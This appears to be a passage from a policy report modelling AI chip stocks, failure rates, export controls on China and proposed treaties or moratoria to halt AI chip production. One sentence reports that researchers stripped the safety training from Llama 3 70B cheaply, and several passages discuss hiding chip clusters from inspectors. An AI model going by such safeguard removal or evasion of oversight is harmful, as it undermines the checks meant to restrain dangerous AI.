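| UBS, via TrendForce | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
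| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Advanced machines unlikely until after 2030 | The same |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm chips at commercial scale around 2035 | 5 nm chips at commercial scale in the late 2030s |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, via Reuters | No forecast | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |

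The AI Futures Project based its dates on how long ASML took to make similar progress. It judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines from 2007. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nm 8 years after that, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production 3 years later. At that pace, China would reach 7 nm between 2033 and 2036. A second method, which counts from the start of each industry's development work, gives 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV and 2038 to 2044 for EUV.

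Most of the disagreement is about what counts as success. UBS thinks China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, which is further behind than the AI Futures Project places it, yet UBS forecasts an earlier date. UBS is forecasting volume production of immersion scanners, which needn't be good enough for 7 nm. ASML shipped the first of its main line of immersion scanners in 2009, five years later. Patel's "pre-commercial" EUV machines could also arrive by 2030 without contradicting the other forecasts, because ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

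*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* overstates how much the news of series production in July 2026 embarrassed the AI Futures Project, whose forecast was a month old. The forecasters had expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine comparable to ASML's 2009 model in 2027. If Aishengna has one in 2026, the same method gives 2032 to 2035 for 7 nm, only a year earlier than the original forecast.

A better objection is that ASML's history may be a poor guide. TSMC started making 7 nm chips in 2018 partly because it had spent years developing the rest of the process. SMIC already has a working 7 nm process, so a good enough Chinese scanner could be used in it right away. China also knows which approaches failed, employs people who built ASML's machines, and can take foreign scanners apart. Its suppliers don't need a business case because the state is paying. The national chip fund's latest round is $48 billion,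 and lithography is one of its stated targets.

On the other hand, ASML could rely on companies such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories, and a single missing part can hold up the whole machine. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for DUV lithography and have barely begun work on those for EUV. Researchers at Tsinghua University are trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin plasma, but that work is at an early stage.

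AI could shorten the development time. The AI Futures Project points out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. More capable systems might improve simulations, run automated laboratories and get more information out of each experiment. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and test materials, so the forecasters consider the size of the effect very uncertain and don't estimate it. A rival under blockade could use its existing chips to run the AI.

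### Denial against substitution

To make a rival's stock shrink, a controller has to withhold replacements long enough for many chips to fail, and it has to do so before the rival can make its own. The time it has is

**years of effective denial = year of substitution − year of cutoff − years that stockpiles last**

Suppose the controller stopped supplying chips and machines in 2027, and China's stockpiles lasted two years, as Huawei's did. If China could replace ASML's scanners in 2035, it would go without new chips for six years. In that time it would lose 11% of its chips if 2% failed each year, or 26% if 5% did. If Patel is right that China could replace the scanners in 2030, it would lose only 2% to 5%. Even these figures overstate the effect of the cutoff, because they assume that China makes no AI chips in the meantime, although its fabs have hundreds of ASML scanners.

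Chips will probably wear out too late to help starve China of computing power. If the silicon lasts about ten years before failure rates climb, chips from 2026 would start to wear out around 2036. By then, according to most of these forecasts, China will be making its own immersion scanners.

China could also keep its stock from shrinking without reaching commercial scale. At the pessimistic 5% failure rate, replacing failed Ascends would take about 85,000 H100e a year, or 16% of what Huawei's 950s add in 2026. By the earlier estimate, making all those 950s takes the equivalent of 2.4 ASML scanners, so making the replacements would take about 0.4. If Chinese scanners did a tenth as much useful work, four would be enough, and Aishengna plans to have built about 25 by the end of 2027. A production line needs more machines than this, and nobody has shown that a Chinese scanner can print 7 nm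 patterns. But China could probably hold its stock steady years before it reached the milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Even a cruder process might be enough to keep the stock from shrinking. Nvidia's V100, which developers used to train leading models in 2020, was made on a 12 nm process. Prominent Chinese researchers and executives have proposed that China reach stable 14 nm production on domestic equipment by 2030, when the current five-year plan ends. It takes about eight V100s to match one H100, so replacing 85,000 H100e a year would take some 670,000 chips of that class. They would use more than three times as much electricity as the equivalent H100s.

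Denying China foreign lithography machines would also lead it to replace them with its own sooner, as ASML's finance chief has argued about the MATCH Act. Export controls have already led Chinese fabs to buy more domestic etching and deposition tools, and a full cutoff would push them to buy more domestic lithography tools too.

A controller that only wants to stay ahead of China has more time. Immersion scanners would let China keep making chips of roughly today's density, but going much further without EUV gets steadily more expensive. UBS, the AI Futures Project and the Korean experts all expect China to take about a decade or longer to produce commercial EUV machines. TSMC plans to start production of a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028, and Epoch AI expects it to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030.

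## A draft treaty and a proposed moratorium that rely on chip production

So far the controller has denied chips to a rival while making as many as possible for itself. Some people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build would use the same factories to restrain everyone, including the factories' owners.

### Gwern's case for regulating fabs

The idea is older than the current AI boom. Between 2009 and 2012 a writer named Berglas proposed a ban on faster processors, to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power", but later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern examines whether governments could slow the long trend of chips getting faster and cheaper. Gwern was mainly thinking of brain emulation, copying a human brain into software, which would need enormous computing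 power. Gwern leaves open whether a slowdown would be good.

Gwern compares fabs to the knot of a bow tie because many suppliers feed into them and countless products come out, but fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. TSMC was planning a fab that would cost more than $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars, so nobody could easily replace a few huge fabs with many small ones. Gwern thought states could shut fabs down but terrorists couldn't, because guarding a fab costs very little compared with building one.

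Accidents had already shown how sensitive supply was. In December 2010, a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut the world's flash-memory output by 7.5%. The next year, floods in Thailand hit a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, and the backup company Backblaze waited two years for its cost per gigabyte to return to its earlier level. Both accidents affected only new supply, and people kept using the hard drives they already owned, probably for longer than planned. A halt at the factories can slow growth within months, but these cases give no reason to think it would reduce the stock already in use.

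Gwern was somewhat encouraged that nuclear weapons had spread to far fewer countries than people expected in the 1940s. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, whereas a ban on better chips would hurt the leading chipmakers most. Gwern also thought China was unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth and regards international agreements as biased against it. When Gwern wrote, every leading fab was within reach of American forces, but fabs in mainland China now make AI chips too.

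### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the idea into a 15-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The researchers want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will.

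The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 model took, and would need approval for runs above 10²². Enforcing those limits requires knowing where the chips are. Under Article V, members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely.

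The 120-day deadline is optimistic even by the schedule in the draft's appendix. Under that schedule, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they would have two years to find the smallest clusters.

Article VI covers production. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fabrication of logic dies and memory, through packaging, to installation in a declared site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly output at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips" and modest expansion, so no member could stockpile chips before leaving.

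Members could normally sell chips to each other, provided inspectors tracked them. Both the United States and China would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, and countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. Scher and colleagues explain that chip sales have a fairly short-term effect because an AI chip's life cycle is "typically only a few years", while machines can keep making chips for many years. They worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

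Guarding chipmaking machines more strictly than chips makes sense, because a fab that made a million chips a year would add five million in five years. But the stated reason, the life cycle of chips, is weak. At a failure rate of 2% a year, a country that left the treaty with a million chips would still have about 900,000 after five years. Owners replace chips before they fail because better ones come out, yet Article VIII would ban research into faster or more efficient chips. Once owners had bought the best existing design, they would have little reason to replace a working chip, so the treaty would lengthen that life cycle.

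A country that wanted to leave the draft treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable both its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines, so the withdrawal rules don't depend on chips wearing out. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions, so a determined country might refuse to comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, raises the same problem for shared export controls, which seem hard to make robust against a member that later breaks the deal.

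If inspectors couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. This would leave fewer chips for anyone to divert, but the world would lose whatever useful work the banned chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that satellite images and electricity readings could confirm that a fab had closed.

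### Why the draft gathers old chips

Scher and colleagues argue that controlling production and waiting for the existing stock to dwindle would not be enough, even though new chips would soon greatly outnumber old ones. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and even a small share of the total could be used for training that exceeds the treaty's limit.

Suppose a government hid 100,000 H100s, and after many years wear-out had destroyed 99% of them. At half its rated 8-bit speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the survivors would reach the treaty's limit in

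10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

If the chips instead failed at a steady 2% a year, more than 400 years would pass before too few remained to count as a cluster under the treaty.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would also be hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They also note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would have to find the missing chips through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

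Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two, including the MIRI draft, would cap it or restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt new production today because so few companies make the essential parts. They also conclude that, as violations come to require less computing power, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Controlling production would make that search easier, because inspectors would have to find the old chips only once if every new chip went to a monitored site.

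The draft treaty would have each government collect the chips on its own territory, where it can demand records and use its police. This avoids the difficulty of recalling chips from unwilling owners abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips under eminent domain if it paid for them. Relying on governments to collect their own chips works only if they want the treaty to succeed. A government that wanted to cheat would be in charge of finding its own hidden chips, with foreign inspectors checking its work.

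### The 2026 moratorium proposal

*We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by technology executive Knaan Harpaz, makes a simpler proposal, to stop producing and selling new AI chips for training clusters. Harpaz starts from open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones by between a few months and a year and a half. Researchers removed the safety training from one such model, Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. Harpaz argues that however careful the leading companies are, someone else will soon release an equally capable model without working safeguards, and that only a shortage of chips can prevent this.

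The post also argues for acting soon. The seven largest American technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500 share index in early 2026, so a halt would already hurt ordinary savers and probably cause a recession. Knaan Harpaz expects the economic damage to grow until no government could bear it.

The post drew few replies. One commenter doubted that a halt was getting politically harder, because public concern about wages was growing. The commenter also thought Knaan Harpaz was overconfident about verification and asked how hard it would be to hide a training run spread over several sites. Knaan Harpaz answered that the moratorium doesn't depend on detecting training runs, only on watching fabs, which are much harder to hide. Another complaint was that the text, written with help from language models, sounded machine-written.

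That answer is right about new chips but doesn't address the commenter's question about old ones. Knaan Harpaz thinks frontier training needs clusters of more than 50,000 chips. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that is enough for a thousand such clusters. A halt also wouldn't stop smaller developers from releasing capable models. With 10,000 of the chips that DeepSeek used for V3, a developer could repeat that run in 12 days. According to the post, existing chips might be enough for dangerous training, and the moratorium is necessary but perhaps insufficient.

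Better algorithms would also add far more capability than chip failures took away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, one chip could do the training work that takes 243 (3⁵) chips today, while failures would remove only a tenth of the stock. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into algorithms as well as hardware, although its authors say they dislike having to do so. Knaan Harpaz relies on hardware controls alone and lists faster algorithmic progress as a way the plan could fail. To keep developers from using all the accumulated improvements at once when the moratorium ended, Harpaz suggests raising the limit on new chips gradually.

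Enforcement is weaker than the post implies. It relies partly on export controls on EUV machines, on the grounds that cutting-edge fabs need them, but SMIC already makes AI chips without them. Beijing would have to order any halt in China.

### What changes when everyone stops

A Chinese order to stop would end the domestic production that more than replaces China's failed chips, something American export controls have not managed to do. China's stock would then change only through failures and smuggling. The United States would stop adding chips too, so China would no longer fall further behind.

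A shared halt gives a rival less reason to build its own supply chain, because the rival could keep its position without more fabs if everyone observed the halt. Building a new fab would also be a large, visible violation.

But China has so much less computing power than the United States that its leaders might prefer to narrow the gap before agreeing to a freeze. Knaan Harpaz, however, argues that China should welcome a freeze because it is losing the race, and a freeze would lock in a manageable gap. If Chinese leaders expected the gap to widen every year, an early freeze would be better for them than a late one.

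How quickly someone could restart production also matters. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the advanced chip supply chain. That estimate is for a country starting without such a supply chain. SMIC could restart an idle production line much sooner, probably within months if it had kept its engineers and maintained the machines. The coalition would have to dismantle fabs or remove their machines to ensure that a country that broke the agreement needed years to resume production. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling the supply chain and destroying existing chips because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough to let people keep using them.

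### Replacing old chips with monitored ones

Continued production could also help if every new chip had a built-in way to check or limit its use, because ordinary replacement would gradually remove chips that lacked one. Whoever controlled the factories would supply replacements only to owners who accepted monitoring.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip that each count down an allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner installs a new digitally signed licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it inspects everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A cheaper option would adapt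 the counters that H100s already have, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

None of the more secure designs exists as a working product. The published estimates of how long they would take are:

| Route | Development | Introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, Scher and colleagues | 2–5 years | 4 years | 6–9 years |
| Retrofitting old chips, Scher and colleagues | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
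| New chips with metering, Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

Most of the numbers come from a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, so the three forecasts are not independent. Scher and colleagues' own estimate of one or two years for retrofitting is more optimistic and assumes that inspectors already know where the chips are. Less secure versions could be ready within months.

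Four years is a reasonable time for new chips to take over only if production keeps growing quickly. If the world's chip stock multiplied by 2.5 each year, chips from the last four years would provide 97% of its computing power. If the coalition capped production at the number of chips that failed, and 2% failed each year, only 8% of the stock would be new after four years. A strict cap would keep unmonitored chips in use for much longer. Even with fast growth, about 92% of the old chips would still work after four years, so someone could gather them into a secret cluster.

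Governments could speed this up by exchanging new chips for old ones. If sales grow as assumed earlier, chipmakers will sell about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, factories could replace the world's stock in 20 months. Persuading owners to hand over working chips would be harder than making the new ones. The MIRI draft includes payments for owners who give up their chips, and it counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If 2% of 20 million chips failed each year, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of 400,000 chips annually. The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission, since repair shops like those in China could otherwise return unmonitored chips to service.

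The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says this can be done without hardware changes or kill switches. Knowing where chips are would help inspectors find hidden clusters but wouldn't show what the chips were computing. Scher and colleagues also warn that owners could decline to install the necessary update.

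Chips that need regular licences would let the controller cut off a rival much faster than waiting for chips to wear out. If licences lasted a year, the controller could disable every such chip within a year by refusing renewals, whereas about 2% would fail on their own in that time. A rival would foresee this and might prefer its old chips or Huawei's, even if they were slower. Ansari warns that developing and introducing the hardware could take roughly the whole period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for anyone to impose it.

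### Who would hold the power

The MIRI draft would give control mainly to Washington and Beijing. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto production limits, transfers of machines and changes to the treaty. Other countries could join the council only if its members agreed. The council could also have the power to disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. A country such as India or Brazil would get chips by joining the treaty, but owning them would give it much less independence than it does now. If it stayed out, it would normally get no AI chips and would need the coalition's permission to buy many other advanced chips.

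The vetoes stop China and the United States from using the system alone against each other, but they also weaken it. A surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft's main remedy is to let each of them run its own intelligence operation. Either could also prevent the coalition from relaxing the restrictions, however safe everyone else thought AI had become.

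Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and records of what researchers are doing. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Since the proposed controls would themselves concentrate power, this argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence may come soon and would put power in so few hands.

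To guard against a member leaving, the treaty's drafters mention chips that need licences from several countries, or switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. Requiring several countries' approval makes it harder for one government to seize control, but lets any one of them stop everyone's chips. As a last resort, the draft also permits members to sabotage, seize or bomb hardware in a country that is trying to build superintelligence. Gwern predicted with near certainty that no country would ever attack a chip factory to delay AI, because the United States had a stronger reason to attack the Soviet nuclear programme and did not.

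Knaan Harpaz's post gives less detail about who would be in charge. It suggests an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The halt would end once researchers could give meaningful guarantees about how models behave, but the post doesn't specify who would decide whether they had.

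## A complete cut-off, calculated

Suppose a controller simultaneously stopped selling a rival chips and chipmaking machines, stopped servicing its equipment, blocked all smuggling and ended every rental contract. This section estimates how much computing power the rival would lose, and how soon. The calculation is this report's own and uses estimates from earlier sections. Its assumptions are simple enough that readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers.

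**dS/dt = −hS + D + L**

*S* is the rival's installed stock in H100e, *t* is time in years, and d*S*/d*t* is the stock's rate of change. The annual failure rate is *h*, and home production and leakage are *D* and *L*, both in H100e per year. This is the yearly calculation from the start of the report, except that chips now fail continuously instead of all at the end of the year, which makes little difference at low failure rates.

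The stock holds steady when *D* + *L* equals *hS*, the break-even production. If *h*, *D* and *L* never change, the stock drifts towards a long-run level of (*D* + *L*)/*h*, wherever it started:

**S(t) = (D + L)/h + [S₀ − (D + L)/h] · e^(−ht)**

*S₀* is the stock on the day of the cut-off. A rival that gets 10,000 H100e a year and loses 5% of its stock a year eventually has 200,000, whether it began with a million or with none. The gap between its stock and that level halves every 14 years.

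### Which failure rates to use

The 30% yearly loss rate in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, is the wrong number to use for *h*, even though the model's equation for the world's computing hardware is almost the same as the one here. *GATE* cites the Titan study for this rate but says it covers technological obsolescence as well as physical damage. That may be reasonable for an economy in which everyone can buy the newest chips, but in a blockade it would count working chips as lost. Titan's recorded failures averaged only about 4% a year.

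The calculation uses four constant failure rates. Two per cent is near the top of the most likely range for young chips, 5% is the pessimistic case, and 9% is the upper limit, which counts every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip.

The last rate, 20%, is for a rival that can't repair anything. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) treated hardware failures as a minor cost because Nvidia repairs or replaces defective GPUs under warranty, but a blockade would remove that warranty. The same paper reports one to two failures a week on the 384 A100s that trained the BLOOM model. At 1.5 a week, 78 chips would fail in a year, or 20% of the total. IBM's records lead to a similar number. If 2% of its servers failed each month and nobody repaired them, 22% would be gone in a year.

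Twenty per cent is still an extreme assumption. Kim and colleagues note that many faults clear with a restart on the same hardware. And Chinese workshops already repair Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help.

### A rival with no fabs

If the rival makes no chips and smuggles none in, *D* and *L* are zero and the stock shrinks as e^(−*ht*), halving every (ln 2)/*h* ≈ 0.693/*h* years.

Constant rates leave out wear-out, so the table also includes a curve on which the share of chips still working after *t* years is

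**exp(−(t/8)³)**

This is a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 3. The failure rate is 0.6% a year when a chip is one year old, 5% at three years and 21% at six. About 95% of the chips still work after three years, 66% after six and half after seven. The curve is an assumption, since nobody has measured late-life failures in AI chips. Chips fail more slowly on this curve than on those Min and colleagues fitted to Titan's faulty boards, but faster than a ten-year design life for the silicon would suggest.

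| Failures | Half the stock is gone after | In hardware generations | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 17 | 90% | 82% |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 7 | 78% | 61% |
| 9% a year | 7.7 years | 4 | 64% | 41% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 2 | 37% | 14% |
| Wear-out curve | 7 years | 3.5 | 78% | 14% |

This calculation assumes a new chip generation every two years, roughly Nvidia's pace. The H100 began shipping in 2022, the B200 in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the next one, Feynman, in 2028. If 5% of the rival's chips failed each year, it would still have half of them when the controller's chips were seven generations newer.

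The wear-out curve leaves as many chips working after five years as a steady 5% annual failure rate would, but after ten years it leaves as few as a steady 20% rate. Wear-out would be of little use to a controller that needed results within one four-year presidential term, because 88% of the chips would still work at the end of it. If the controller could hold a coalition together for two terms, more than 60% of the chips would fail in that time.

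The wear-out figures are based on every chip being new on the day of the cut-off. In a fast-growing stock, the average chip is almost a year old by then, and allowing for one year of prior use brings the halfway point forward from seven years after the cut-off to six.

Withholding replacement chips eventually works against a country or company with no fabs of its own. But it works quickly only in the 20% case, which assumes that the rival repairs no faults.

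### China

China has fabs, so *D* isn't zero. It had about 1.8 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. To keep that stock steady, it needs 36,000 H100e a year at a 2% annual failure rate, 90,000 at 5%, or about 160,000 at 9%.

Huawei alone is making about 880,000 H100e in 2026, between five and ten times break-even production at 9% or 5%. A complete cut-off would end the part of that output that depends on foreign memory, but the chips with Chinese memory would still come to roughly 500,000 H100e. That is more than three times break-even production at 9% and more than five times at 5%.

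With *D* fixed at 500,000, *L* at zero and failures at 5% a year, China's stock would double to 3.6 million H100e in five years and keep rising towards 10 million. At 9%, it would reach 3.2 million in five years and keep rising towards 5.6 million. The stock would stay level only if 28% of China's chips failed permanently each year. The result therefore depends heavily on *h*. Treating the 30% from *GATE* as a failure rate would imply that China's stock was about to shrink.

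These figures probably understate China's position. They leave out Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, whose chips totalled about 200,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. They also assume production stays at its 2026 level, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. However, the stock that needs replacing has also grown. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and subtracting 5% for failures gives about 2.6 million H100e at the end of that year, so break-even production at a 5% failure rate would be 130,000 H100e.

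If China could add only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and added about 120,000 H100e each year, the figure for 2026, its original stock of 1.8 million H100e would still grow at a 5% annual failure rate. At 9%, the stock would shrink to 1.5 million after ten years and never fall below 1.3 million.

Smuggling could also keep the stock up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025 (range 189,000 to 1.29 million). Even the low end is twice what China needs to replace its losses if 5% of its stock wears out each year. If the controller stopped 90% of the median flow and Chinese fabs made nothing, the remaining 48,000 a year would hold the stock at 960,000 H100e in the long run, a little over half of what China had at the end of 2025.

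A complete cut-off would hurt China soonest by ending its companies' access to rented chips abroad. They rent about a million H100e there, more than a third of the computing power they can use. Chip failures at 5% a year would take about nine years to remove as much.

### If the fabs decline too

China's stock can shrink only if the fabs falter. Suppose a ban on servicing gradually disables their lithography machines, so that production falls by a constant proportion each year:

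**D(t) = D₀ · e^(−mt)**

*D₀* is production at the start and *m* is the rate of decline. With no leakage, the stock is then

**S(t) = S₀ · e^(−ht) + D₀ · [e^(−mt) − e^(−ht)] / (h − m)**

The stock keeps growing until production drops below break-even, then begins to fall. The table starts from a stock of 1.8 million H100e and production of 500,000 a year.

| Decline in production | Failures | Stock peaks at | Peak comes after | Back to 1.8 million after |
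|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 2% | 3.4 million | 10 years | 47 years |
| 20% a year | 5% | 2.8 million | 6 years | 20 years |
| 20% a year | 9% | 2.4 million | 4 years | 11 years |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2.3 million | 3 years | 17 years |
| Halves every year | 5% | 2.1 million | 2 years | 7 years |
| Halves every year | 9% | 2.0 million | 1.5 years | 4 years |

Even if output halved and 5% of chips failed every year, China would have as much computing power seven years into the blockade as on the first day, and the MATCH Act would expire after five years.

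Assuming that output halves every year also favors the controller. AI chips need the equivalent of only a few of the 343 immersion scanners in China, so a government that put AI first could sustain their production by letting other production suffer. The table also assumes that no Chinese scanner will become good enough to replace a foreign one. By most forecasts, some will be good enough well before the stock returns to its starting level in the slower cases.

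If every Chinese fab stopped production immediately and permanently, China would be in the same position as a rival without fabs. It would have half its stock of chips left after 14 years if 5% wore out each year. Only war or a decision by China seems likely to cause such a halt.

### Falling behind

A rival's position relative to the controller changes much faster. If the controller's stock multiplies by *g* each year while the rival gets nothing new, the ratio between them grows after *t* years by a factor of

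**gᵗ · e^(ht)**

If the controller's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's latest figure for the world, while a rival's stayed frozen for four years, the ratio between them would grow about 46-fold (2.6⁴). Failures at 9% a year would multiply this by only a little under 1.5. At that rate, failures alone would take 42 years to open a 46-fold gap.

| Controller's growth | No failures | 5% a year | 9% a year | 20% a year |
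|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 46 | 56 | 66 | 102 |
| 2.1-fold | 19 | 24 | 28 | 43 |
| 1.5-fold | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| None | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Each number is how many times further behind the rival is after four years, or two hardware generations.

The table includes a 2.1-fold row because growth of 2.6-fold a year may not last. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's yearly output will rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. Some rivals would compare themselves with a faster-growing company, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer whose computing power was frozen for four years would fall 256 times further behind a company that kept up that pace.

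If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, failures would matter more, but the controller's purchases would still cause most of the widening gap with its rivals. The controller's own chips fail too, but in a stock that grows at a steady rate, this makes the total a few per cent smaller without changing its growth rate, so it doesn't alter the table.

Engineers who plan data centres in orbit face a similar problem, because replacing a chip there takes a rocket. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds the failure rate to the rate at which newer hardware improves, then calculates how much work a satellite does over its life relative to the best hardware of the day. The same formula fits a blockaded rival if the growth of the controller's stock takes the place of better hardware. With *γ* for the natural logarithm of *g*, the rival's relative work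 over *T* years is

**(1 − e^(−(h + γ)T)) / (h + γ)**

If no chips failed and the controller didn't grow, the rival's four years of work would count as 4. If the controller grows 2.6-fold a year, that work counts as 1.02, and 5% failures lower it to 0.98. Nearly all of the rival's loss in a race therefore comes from the controller buying more chips.

China's case shows both effects. With 500,000 new H100e and 5% failures a year, its stock would grow 1.8-fold in four years. Over the same period, the ratio of the controller's stock to China's would grow 25-fold if the controller's stock grew 2.6-fold a year. American officials could then truthfully report a great success even though China had more computing power than ever.

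### A halt everywhere

Under a treaty like MIRI's, the controller could stop making chips for itself too. If all countries stopped, *D* would be zero everywhere, and the world's stock of chips would change only through failures. If failure rates were equal, each country's share of that stock would stay the same.

The earlier extrapolation puts the world's stock at about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, up from 20 million at the end of 2025. If production then stopped, failures at a pessimistic 5% a year would take 18 years, or nine hardware generations, to bring the stock back to 20 million. At 9% it would take 10 years, and at 2% it would take 46.

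On the wear-out curve it takes just under 8 years, and after 12 years less than 2 million H100e would be left. Only on the wear-out curve and in the 20% case, in which owners repair nothing, would the world lose more than four-fifths of its AI computing power within ten years without anyone finding or collecting a chip.

Wear-out could also shift the balance between countries. If one owner's chips were seven years old and another's were eight, 51% of the first owner's chips would still work, compared with 37% of the second's. Whoever had bought most recently would gain from the halt, so each side might want to delay signing until it had received one more delivery.

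A treaty that allowed only replacement chips would require little production. A stock of 50 million H100e losing 5% a year would need 2.5 million H100e of replacements annually, about one month's sales at the 2026 rate.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reached a compatible conclusion about a milder policy, in which an official reserve would buy new chips and release them gradually. It predicted that this would slow AI progress without reversing it, partly because people would keep the chips they already had. A halt is stricter because the total stock of chips would stop growing, but it would also leave existing chips running. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, goes further, saying that the wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. That holds for at least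 a decade at every constant failure rate up to 9%.

### Which inputs matter most

Whether China's stock of computing power grows depends mostly on production and smuggling. Raising the assumed failure rate from 2% to 9% adds about 126,000 H100e to the yearly loss. Losing foreign memory cuts Huawei's yearly output by 380,000 H100e, and the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 differ by 1.1 million H100e. Better failure records therefore wouldn't settle the question.

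Uncertainty about the size of the stock doesn't change the result either. ChinaTalk's ranges for chips inside China add up to between 1.1 million and 3 million H100e. If China has 3 million and 9% fail each year, it would need 270,000 H100e of replacements a year, a little over half of what Huawei can make with Chinese memory.

The choice of unit might matter more, because H100e ignores memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, but each has slightly more bandwidth than an H100. By a rough tally of chip specifications, China's stock has the bandwidth of about 4 million H100s, and break-even production at 5% would be 200,000. The Ascend 950s with Chinese memory would supply about 650,000 by the same measure, which is a narrower margin than in H100e but still more than three times break-even.

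If a rival has no fabs, its loss of computing power depends only on the failure rate, and the age at which wear-out sets in matters most. Changing the 8 in the wear-out curve to 5 moves the halfway point from 7 years to 4.4, and changing it to 12 moves it to 10.6.

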